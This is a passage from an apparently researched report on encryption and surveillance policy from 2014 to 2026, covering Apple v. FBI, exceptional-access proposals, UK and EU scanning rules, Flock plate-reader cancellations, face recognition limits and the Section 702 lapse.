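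Unlike PGP, these defaults protected people who had never chosen encryption. They also meant that a company could receive a valid warrant and have nothing readable to hand over. From 2014, governments shifted from arguing about who could have strong encryption, as they had in the 1990s, to arguing about whether a company should be free to sell a product that it could not open itself.

In 2014 James Comey, then the FBI's director, complained that the law "hasn't kept pace with technology". *Why New Calls to Subvert Commercial Encryption Are Unjustified* (2020), a paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes restrictions on encryption, covers the dispute from then on.

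### What the court ordered Apple to do

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and police killed them both. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for work, but did not know the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses and imposed increasingly long waits between guesses.

On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to supply software that would disable the iPhone's automatic erasure and the delays between passcode guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The software would leave the encryption intact but remove the protections that made a short passcode safe. The FBI could not write this software itself, because an iPhone accepts system software only if it carries Apple's digital signature. Apple had designed the phone so that each guess took about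 80 milliseconds. Without the erasure and delays, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes, and all million six-digit ones about 22 hours. Trying every six-character code of lowercase letters and digits would take about five and a half years.

Apple argued, as MediaPost reported, that once such software existed, people could use it to hack other phones. It also feared the precedent, because the government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The act is not specific to terrorism, so a ruling that it covered this phone could be applied to any phone. Two weeks later, another magistrate refused the government a similar order in a Brooklyn drug case.

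Six weeks after Pym's order, the FBI dropped its demand because a forensic company it had hired had broken into the phone. Apple avoided a possible defeat only because of this break-in, and no higher court decided whether the government could make Apple write the software.

### Rival polls on the iPhone

Two polls taken within days of the order had opposite results. Pew Research Center published its question wording in *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), and Ipsos, polling for the news agency Reuters, published its own in *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016).

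| | Pew | Reuters/Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given for unlocking | "accessing the iPhone is an important part of their ongoing investigation" | None |
| Reason given for refusing | "unlocking the iPhone could compromise the security of other users' information" | Apple fears "it will be forced to help the government in future cases", "opening the door for hackers" |
| Question | Whether Apple should or should not unlock the iPhone | "Do you agree or disagree with Apple's decision to oppose the court order?" |
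| Against Apple | 51% | 35% |
| For Apple | 38% | 46% |
| No opinion | 11% | 20% |
| Sample | 1,002 adults by phone, 18–21 February | 1,284 adults online, 19–23 February |

The FBI led by 13 points in one poll, and Apple led by 11 in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Daily Dot attributed the difference to Reuters' failure to explain why the government wanted the phone, and other results from the Reuters/Ipsos poll support that explanation. In that poll, 46% agreed that the government should be able to look at data on Americans' phones "to protect against terror threats", and 42% disagreed. Respondents overall had backed Apple after hearing its reasons, but they leaned slightly towards the government when the question mentioned terrorism.

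The form of the question probably mattered less, though people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016) also reported whether likely voters agreed with Apple's decision, and 36% agreed while 50% disagreed. The samples differed as well. Ipsos drew its respondents from online panels, and younger people were much more supportive of Apple, with 64% of those aged 18 to 39 backing the company, according to the Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News.

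Both poll questions used the word "unlock", so that wording cannot explain the gap between their results. WGBH (2016) pointed out that the court had actually asked Apple to help the FBI get past the erase function, and a Pew researcher defended the simpler wording.

In Pew's sample, 24% had heard nothing about the court order, yet only 11% gave no opinion, so at least 13% gave an opinion on a case they had not heard about. Public opinion was also less favorable to privacy than it had been after Snowden. Elmer-DeWitt (2016) noted that when Pew asked its long-running question on anti-terrorism policies in December 2015, 56% worried that the government was doing too little to protect the country and 28% that it had gone too far in restricting civil liberties.

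In a fourth February poll, by Morning Consult, 51% of registered voters wanted Apple to unlock the phone, according to Fox News' *Americans are siding with the FBI in iPhone battle with Apple* (2016). By March another poll found the country evenly divided, Fortune (2016) reported. ITIF later wrote that polls had found more Americans on Apple's side, but only one of the four February polls did. Apple's customers kept their protection even though the public was at best split.

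### The argument over exceptional access

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts published the main technical case against exceptional access, *Keys Under Doormats*, in July 2015. Several of them had written the 1997 paper against key recovery.

One objection to giving the authorities a master key is that a thief who stole it could read old messages. Modern messaging apps change keys constantly and delete the used ones, so someone who steals a key today cannot read last year's conversations. If a user sends 10,000 messages, each with its own key, a thief who gets one key can read one message. But if the app also has to encrypt every key to the master key, a thief who gets the master key can read all 10,000, and everybody else's too.

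"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argued that a master key to encrypted data would make whoever kept it a target for foreign intelligence services. It cited the recent theft of personnel files from the US government as evidence that officials guard secrets poorly. It also argued that adding access features makes software more complicated and so more prone to mistakes, as happened with the Clipper chip. A company that builds access for one government will also face the same demand from others, including governments that jail their critics.

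The Salt Typhoon intrusions later gave some support to the point about targets. Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies, and the FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information the companies had gathered under US court orders. Lawful wiretap systems differ from a master key for messages, but both put what a spy would want in one place.

In defence of police access, a British government spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". ITIF answers that a warrant gives officers the right to look, not a guarantee of finding anything. That is correct as law, but police can drill into a locked safe and may have no way to read a well-encrypted message, so they have lost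 something real. They have also exaggerated the loss. The FBI's director repeatedly said that encryption had kept investigators out of nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, but the bureau later admitted that the number was significantly inflated.

Two GCHQ officials tried to answer the technical objection in a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare. They proposed that a messaging service should quietly add the police to a suspect's chat as an extra participant. This "ghost" would require no master key and no change to the cryptography. The proposal avoids the worst scenarios in the 2015 paper, but the app would have to hide the ghost from the other people in the chat. Users could then no longer fully trust the list of participants, and anyone who took control of the company's servers could try the same method. France considered a similar scheme, but legislators removed it after cybersecurity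 and civil liberties experts objected, according to Forno's *Governments continue losing efforts to gain backdoor access to secure communications*.

The disagreement has narrowed since Clipper, and few people now defend a single store of keys. People still disagree about whether a weakness that affects only named suspects is possible and, if it is, whether the public should accept it.

### The United States: bills without a mandate

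Congress never required exceptional access. In December 2019 Senator Lindsey Graham told Apple and Facebook that legislation would follow if they did not give police access to encrypted data, and in June 2020 he introduced the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act. It would have required companies to decrypt data when a judge ordered it, effectively ruling out end-to-end encryption. Attorney General Barr endorsed the bill, but it never reached a vote.

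The EARN IT Act, also from 2020, approached encryption as a child-abuse issue. Opponents thought provisions in early versions would have pushed companies to scan messages, and the sponsors removed those provisions. They reintroduced the bill in the 2023–24 session, but Forno notes that it did not reach a full vote.

CISA responded to Salt Typhoon by recommending end-to-end encrypted apps, whose keys only the users hold. The government had once promoted phones whose encryption keys it held itself. CISA's advice did not bind the Justice Department or give anyone a right to such apps.

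As in the 1990s, opponents of a mandate have mostly needed Congress to do nothing. They lose that advantage when Congress attaches a measure to a must-pass bill, as EFF fears it will do with the STOP CSAM Act.

### Britain: a secret order under an existing law

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers can already order a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Such an order, called a "technical capability notice", can require a company to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself, and the company may not reveal that it has received one. The Online Safety Act 2023 also lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, make messaging services scan for child abuse material.

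Apple, Meta and Signal said they would withdraw their encrypted apps from Britain rather than comply with such an order, and Ofcom said it would not use the power for now. A commentary in Project Syndicate cited this as proof that "public pressure works". It also cited Australia, which passed a compulsory access law in 2018 but had issued no compulsory notices five years later, though it acknowledged that the Australian power might have been unnecessary.

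Public pressure is harder to apply when the order is secret. In early 2025 Britain gave Apple a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including phone backups, on the user's own devices. The public learned of the notice from the Washington Post. In February Apple withdrew the feature from British users, and Martin thinks this amounted to compliance. Customers elsewhere could still turn it on in November 2026, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

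The most effective pressure seems to have come from Washington. President Trump compared the demand with "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but in November 2026 the British spokesperson was still using the present tense to describe what the notice "simply requires".

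Privacy International, the rights group Liberty and two individuals brought a case in March 2025, which Privacy International explains in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. Apple has brought its own case. In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges ruled on 19 November that ministers had not shown that confirming the notice's existence would harm national security, and then confirmed it. They did not rule on whether the notice was lawful. A hearing on that should follow in the first half of 2027.

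The British government has some public support for scanning encrypted messages. In a 2023 poll, about three-quarters of adults said the law should make technology companies scan private messages for child abuse, even encrypted ones. The NSPCC, a children's charity that campaigns for scanning, paid for the poll, and the question emphasized child abuse. Still, a politician who defended encryption would have to answer the same question, framed the same way.

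### The European Union: who may scan, and whom

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. Critics call the proposal "chat control". A service that cannot read its users' messages could comply only through "client-side scanning", in which the app checks each message on the phone before encrypting it.

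How well scanning messages for child abuse works depends on the target. Software can detect images the authorities already know by computing a kind of fingerprint for each image and comparing it with a list. Detecting new images or "grooming", in which adults approach children for sex, relies on predictions that will sometimes flag innocent people. The IWF, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says matching is effective and protects privacy. Meredith Whittaker of Signal told CyberScoop in 2023 (*Signal's Meredith Whittaker*) that checking everyone's messages against an "opaque database" was mass surveillance however it worked. The list is the weak point of the charity's case, since users cannot see what is on it or notice when a government adds something else.

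Two European polls each found a large majority for their sponsor's position. In 2021 YouGov surveyed ten EU countries for Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, and found about seven in ten people against automatic searches of everyone's messages. Two years later the Commission's Eurobarometer survey found nearly eight in ten in favor of the proposed law. Breyer's question stressed that the software would search everyone's messages, while the Commission's stressed the law's purpose.

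EU member states gave up on compulsory scanning in 2025, after the German government opposed scanning people without suspicion. Companies could still scan private messages voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, in place since 2021. On 26 March 2026 Parliament refused to extend the exemption, by 311 votes to 228 with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Europol, the EU police agency, warned that investigations would suffer, and the exemption lapsed in April.

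The scanning derogation came back in July because of the voting rules. At a second reading, Parliament can reject the member states' text only with a majority of all 720 members, which is 361 votes. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that on 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted not to. The text therefore survived even though most of those voting wanted to reject it. But Parliament also amended it to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications. Amendments need the same 361 votes, so protecting encryption had more support than blocking the scanning did. The member states accepted the amended text, which runs until 3 April 2028.

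Negotiators are now working on permanent rules. They had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The remaining dispute concerns unencrypted messages. Member states want companies to be free to scan all their users, and at least nine governments want this to cover new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific suspects, with a judge's approval. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported that governments were considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators.

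In a document that leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association thinks this could open the way to client-side scanning (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against scanning without suspicion (Breyer 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December, and if they fail, the July rules stay in force.

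### Whether defending encryption produced a legal limit

Congress has not passed a law that stops the government from making companies build backdoors. It came closest in June 2014, when the House voted 293 to 123 to bar the NSA and CIA from spending money on this, but the final spending law left the provision out. The Apple case ended without a precedent, and the defeat of each bill to weaken encryption left the law unchanged.

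Europe has done slightly better at setting legal limits. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a user of the messaging app Telegram challenged a Russian law that required services to help decrypt messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that applying this requirement to end-to-end encryption was disproportionate because it would weaken protection for everyone. This reasoning is similar to the security argument of 2015. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights, so the ruling matters mainly as a precedent for cases against other governments. Britain is still a party to the convention, and the British tribunal will have to consider the judgment if it reaches the merits of the Apple notice.

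The EU's July amendment is a weaker example. EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed it because it "enshrines the protection of encryption". But the amendment limits companies' permission to scan and leaves police powers unchanged. It also expires in 2028, and the same law allowed scanning of unencrypted messages again. Parliament's demand that scanning require suspicion and a judge's approval would go much further, since it would also protect people whose messages a company can read.

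The campaigners have lost some of their allies on that demand. Meta had joined Signal in threatening to leave Britain over encrypted messages. But when the EU exemption lapsed in April 2026, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snapchat called it an "irresponsible failure" and said they would keep scanning voluntarily, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

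## Limits on location tracking and police cameras, 2018–2026

Encryption can protect a message because the sender controls the device that scrambles it, but people can't encrypt their faces, and American states require drivers to display a readable licence plate. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, tried to block the cameras himself. A few times a week, he stood on a busy street and held a roof rake with a yellow sign on the end in front of a police camera. This blocked one camera for as long as he stood there. In September 2026, the Crystal police gave up the cameras altogether.

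If technical wins made people less interested in legal limits, people should have pushed harder for limits where no technical win was possible. Street cameras offer a rough test of this. Phone tracking is a less clear test, because people can leave their phones at home and Google has moved its location records onto users' own devices.

### How cameras identify people

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture and turns it into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. It compares this list with the lists for photos in a database, often mugshots or driving-licence pictures, and returns the closest matches. Police mostly use it after a crime, with a still from a security camera. Live systems check everyone who walks past a camera against a watch list.

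As with Total Information Awareness, a system with a low error rate can still flag many innocent people. If the software wrongly matched different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million driving-licence photos would return about 10 wrong matches. A live system that checked 100,000 passers-by against a list of 1,000 suspects would make 100 million comparisons and raise about 100 false alarms.

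A licence-plate reader photographs each passing car, reads the plate and records the time and place. It alerts police if the plate is on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, but it also stores records of all other cars. The best-known supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Its "Vehicle Fingerprint" feature can pick out a car with no readable plate by its paint or by objects in a truck bed, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*.

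Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, which scan over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley quoted in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026). That is roughly 70 scans a month for every registered vehicle in the country. Because police departments can open their records to one another, thousands of local systems work as a national one. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing over these cameras, notes that police across the country searched the data of Bridgewater, a small Virginia town, millions of times.

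### Carpenter and Chatrie

The third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s, holds that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government relied on this rule to defend getting 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that stored records let police look back at anyone's movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time. The majority called its decision narrow and did not question ordinary security cameras.

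*Chatrie*, the 2026 case about a "geofence" warrant for every phone near a robbed credit union, tested how narrow *Carpenter* was. The government argued that it had obtained only a couple of hours of data and that Okello Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location history. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It set no minimum amount of data for a search and noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on. It also found Google's records more revealing than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres about 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day for the cell-site records, and could suggest which floor of a building the phone was on.

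The vote was 6–3, with Justice Samuel Alito among the dissenters. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The ruling may not help Chatrie, because the trial court had already found the warrant unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence anyway, since officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. It matters more for customers of companies that, unlike Google, still keep location data on their servers. I Am Not the Product, a privacy site, lists Microsoft, Yahoo, Uber and Snap among them.

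Neither ruling required a majority of voters or legislators to care about the issue. But the courts have not yet given drivers the same protection. Judges have long held that people have no expectation of privacy in a single trip on public roads. The Institute for Justice is asking federal courts to require warrants for plate searches in Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California. *Chatrie* should help its argument that police are searching a stored record of everyone's movements, but plate cameras photograph cars only at fixed points on public roads and cannot track anyone indoors.

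### Face recognition bans and their reversals

In May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 to stop city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The ban did not cover private businesses or federal agencies. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and more than a dozen other places followed over the next two years, and Portland, Oregon, also restricted private businesses. Vermont banned nearly all police use in 2020 and Maine passed a strict law in 2021.

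Campaigners could point to evidence that face recognition made more errors with some racial groups than others. A 2019 federal study found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In January 2020, after a false match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. The news came out that June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when city councils were unusually willing to restrict the police.

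Some limits on police use of face recognition were later loosened or expired. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022, with murders rising and the police short of officers, its council voted 4–2 to allow it in investigations of violent crime. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's permission, which the legislature gave a year later, after police argued that the technology produced useful leads. The new law required software to score at least 98% in federal accuracy tests and prohibited live tracking of people in public. Vermont made an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022. That expiry date helped the police, although expiry dates had helped opponents of bulk phone-records collection in 2015.

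San Francisco kept its ban, but in March 2024 about 54% of its voters approved a measure that let police try out new surveillance tools for a year before asking the supervisors for approval. The mayor had presented it as a response to crime.

Police also got around the limits. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, against the city's rules.

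### The campaigns against Flock

The Institute for Justice lists 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. The list leaves out governments that only paused the cameras or switched supplier. It includes Newport, Kentucky, twice, so the total is slightly too high. Only about 20 of the entries date from 2025, so most of the cancellations came in 2026.

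The number of places ending Flock contracts rose sharply in August 2026. Secure Justice, an Oakland campaign group, counted 90 that month, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* also counts suspensions. Common Dreams reported 39 cancellations in the first five months of the year.

The governments that have left are still a small share of Flock's customers. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, so about one in 18 has left if each government on the list represents one agency. Others chose to stay. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) contrasts one of them, Dunwoody, Georgia, with Mountain View, California, where the council voted unanimously to leave.

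Abuse by police officers was the most damaging issue that summer. In August the Washington Post identified more than 50 officers accused or convicted of misusing plate readers, some of them to follow former partners. On 26 August Tempe, a Democratic-leaning city in Arizona, switched its cameras off even though its monthly audits had found no misuse. Three hours later Cave Creek, a Republican-leaning town nearby, did the same. Its officials objected that they could not protect residents' data once other agencies had searched it.

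San Diego's council voted unanimously to end the city's Flock contract on 16 November. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that several members had changed their minds around the time the city learned that an officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim.

Republican governors also acted. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that Florida barred plate readers from state highways on 31 August, after Governor Ron DeSantis said that where people drove was "really none of the government's damn business". In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras when The Texas Tribune was about to report that one agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on the network. These decisions, rather than local campaigns, led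 to some of the cancellations that followed. Several Florida counties cancelled because they had lost their permits, and Hewitt, Texas, did so because it had lost state funding.

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find some 10,000 missing people in a year. It has cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and now makes officers enter a case code before searching. If every agency had used the default, the shorter period would have cut the records stored at any time from about 20 billion to under 5 billion. PBS reports that policing groups still back the technology, and President Trump said in September that he liked the cameras (TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*).

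A cancelled contract is a weak legal limit, because the next council can sign another. Denver dropped Flock but gave a plate-reader contract to a competitor, Axon, in March 2026 (Breached.company, 2026). Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments still have cameras inside the city. Few places went as far as Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, which banned plate readers. El Paso, Texas, required council approval for any future cameras. New Hampshire's law is stronger than any of these measures because it requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle.

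Cancellations can still weaken the network for the governments that remain. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the system had become "less useful" after other local governments left.

### The role of immigration enforcement

The first wave of opposition was largely about deportations. In August 2025, an Illinois audit found that Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection search the state's license plate records, according to a police oversight board's letter published by the City of Berkeley (2026). Evanston and Oak Park, both near Chicago, ended their contracts around that time. That October, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing its data with federal agencies. Michigan Public reported that by February 2026, residents of many cities were urging their leaders to drop the cameras for fear of helping President Trump's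 immigration crackdown. Flock replied that cities control who can search their data.

Concern about immigration officials explains only some of the decisions to leave Flock over this period. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cites an ACLU count of more than 55 places that had left in a year, and attributes the departures to that concern. The Institute for Justice's list gives a short reason for most decisions, but only about six entries name federal access or ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Five of the six date from before the August surge. Many other entries mention only "privacy" or "data sharing", and some of those probably involved immigration too. However, immigration enforcement is an unlikely motive for most of the Republican sheriffs and governors who turned against the cameras in August and September.

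An advertisement also played a part in several cities' decisions to end or suspend their contracts with the license-plate reader company Flock. At the 2026 Super Bowl, Amazon's doorbell-camera company Ring promoted a tool for finding lost dogs. Ring then dropped a partnership with Flock, and the cities acted soon afterward, although Flock had nothing to do with the advert (Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*).

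### Whether people wanted limits more when they had no defence

Pew asked about police use of face recognition in 2019 and again in late 2021, and by June 2026 YouGov was asking about banning it. In the 2021 survey, about two-thirds of respondents expected that widespread use would let police track everyone's location, but far fewer called such use a bad idea. Two national surveys asked about plate readers in 2026. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* reports a YouGov poll of 20,000 people, and the National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* reports a smaller survey.

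| Survey | Question | For police use | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2019 | Is it acceptable for police to use face recognition to assess threats in public places? | 59% | 15% |
| Pew, 2021 | Is widespread police use of face recognition good or bad for society? | 46% | 27% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Flock cameras in your community | 38% | 46% |
| National Policing Institute, 2026 | Police plate readers in your community | 35% | 54% |

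The first two questions differ too much to show a trend in opinion on face recognition. But neither survey found that people wanted to stop the police from using it, although they could hide their faces no more easily than their licence plates. According to Slashdot, plate readers had majority support in 2025, when drivers were no better able to avoid them. The lack of a private defence therefore cannot by itself explain why opinion later turned against them. News of the abuses is a better explanation. *What the Flock?* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 61% of Americans had heard of Flock cameras by September 2026.

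Much of the opposition is also conditional. Police1's *Survey* reports that nearly 60% of the National Policing Institute's respondents would keep existing plate-reader programmes, though 54% opposed the cameras. Pew found a similar pattern in 2013, when people judged existing surveillance more favourably than a hypothetical programme. CivicScience found that 52% of people with an opinion wanted officers to give a case number for every search, while 43% wanted cities to cancel contracts and 41% wanted to block federal agencies. A Harris poll for a camera vendor found that people accept targeted monitoring and dislike the indiscriminate kind, a result that favours the vendor (KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*).

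Stated support for limits was thus no higher for plate readers than it had been for encryption in 1994, when 80% opposed the Clipper chip. But people pressed harder over plate readers. The petition against Clipper had about one signature for every 4,000 American adults. In Wylie, Texas, 700 of about 60,000 residents petitioned the city council over its plate readers, and the council voted unanimously not to renew them. Residents could see the cameras on their own streets, and the officials who paid for them held public meetings a short drive away.

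## The fight over Section 702 and its lapse, 2018–2026

Americans who dislike Section 702, the 2008 law behind the NSA's PRISM programme, can't go to a council meeting and ask for the surveillance to end, as residents who disliked plate readers could. A secret court approves the surveillance once a year, and only Congress can change the rules. Congress gave the law an expiry date, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued.

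### From a yearly certificate to a search for an American

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) to approve "certifications". Each one describes a category of foreign intelligence that the agencies want, without naming individuals, and comes with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. According to the director's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (ODNI, 2026), the court has approved four categories: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The court rejected the first version of the drug trafficking certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out a strict enough test for information about Americans.

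Staff at the NSA and FBI then choose the targets without going back to the court. A target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have, send or receive intelligence in an approved category. They record their reasons and enter the target's phone number or email address, and an American company has to hand over the communications. They don't need to show that the target is a spy or a terrorist, whereas in ordinary FISA surveillance a judge must find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

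If a target in Istanbul emails a cousin in Ohio, the government gets the whole exchange, although it would have needed a court order to target the cousin. Officials call this incidental collection. If one target in ten were in touch with two Americans, the agencies would hold messages from about 70,000 Americans.

Analysts can then search the stored messages for the cousin's name, phone number or email address. This is a US-person query, and it does not require a warrant. The analyst needs a specific factual reason to think the search is likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI can search only material from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025, these were about 3% of all targets, or some 10,600.

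| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets under Section 702 | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Americans' search terms used by the FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Americans' search terms used or approved by the CIA, NSA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Targets under individual FISA court orders | 759 | 602 | 606 |

The FBI's reporting years run from December to November. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the FBI's figure for 2022 as 119,383, so the figure fell by 94% in three years. ODNI attributes the fall to tighter controls and to staff caution about new rules that Congress passed in 2024. Goitein (2026) runs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law institute that wants a warrant requirement. Goitein testified in January that the FBI did not track all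 its searches, so the true number could be much higher.

The table's search figures count terms, not people or searches. One American's name, passport number and three email addresses could count as five terms, while a term that the FBI searched a hundred times counts once. In 2025, 3,934 of the FBI's terms concerned targets or subjects of its investigations, and the FBI used 786 mainly to protect the person they identified, for example from foreign hackers.

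### Whether the searches need a warrant

The government's main argument for Section 702 is that it produces a great deal of intelligence. Members of the congressional intelligence committees say that about 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. That figure does not show how much of the briefing would be lost without Section 702, since agencies often learn the same thing in several ways. But the government has better evidence for Section 702 than it had for the bulk collection of phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that had been unimpressed by the phone programme, concluded in 2014 and again in 2023 that Section 702 was valuable.

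Most critics in Congress accept the surveillance of foreigners but object to searching the collected data for Americans' communications. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that these searches need no warrant because the government already lawfully holds the data. It compares them to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and notes that the FISA court has held four times that an FBI query is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

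One weakness of the comparison is that taxpayers send their returns to the government, whereas the cousin in Ohio wrote to a relative. The government could collect the cousin's emails without a warrant only because the relative is a foreigner abroad, but it then uses them to look into an American. A federal trial court agreed with the critics in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, becoming the first to find that such searches require a warrant, and the case was on appeal in March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

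Critics also cite how the FBI used its freedom to search. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters across the political spectrum, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, members of Congress and journalists. These searches gave both parties a reason to worry. The 2024 rules do not appear to have ended such abuse. EPIC (2026) says a recent FISA court ruling found significant compliance problems affecting Americans' constitutional rights. The government had not published that ruling by early December.

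A warrant rule would protect only Americans. Analysts could still search freely for anybody else, including the relative in Istanbul.

### The renewals of 2018 and 2024

In January 2018 the House voted 256 to 164 and the Senate 65 to 34 to extend Section 702 to the end of 2023. Justin Amash, who had nearly ended bulk phone-records collection in 2013, proposed a broad warrant requirement, which the House rejected 233 to 183. The new law included a much narrower requirement that the FBI get a court order to read the results of some searches in criminal investigations unrelated to national security.

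Shortly before that date, Congress used the annual defence bill to extend the law until April 2024. Nineteen House Republicans then blocked the first attempt at a longer renewal, after Donald Trump, then out of office, urged them to "kill FISA". Republican leaders cut the renewal from five years to two to win their votes.

On 12 April 2024 the House voted on an amendment by Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican, to require a warrant for US-person queries, with exceptions such as emergencies. It failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Republicans backed it by 128 to 86, while Democrats opposed it by 126 to 84 after the Biden administration had lobbied against it. The House then passed the renewal by 273 to 147, and the Senate followed by 60 to 34.

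The new law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, banned FBI searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, except to meet disclosure duties in court cases or to prevent death or serious injury. It also required an FBI lawyer to approve searches that run many terms at once. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the law. But it added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and widened the range of American companies the government can compel to help.

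Five days after the tie, supporters of limits won a different vote when the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying from data brokers any information they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. The Biden administration opposed it, and the Senate never took it up. House leaders had kept it out of the Section 702 renewal, which had a deadline, so senators could ignore it without letting Section 702 lapse.

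### How the law lapsed in June 2026

The two-year renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump was president again and now wanted Congress to renew the law without changes. Members of both parties refused, and House Speaker Mike Johnson twice failed to advance a renewal, according to the Brennan Center. Congress postponed the expiry date twice, the second time to 12 June.

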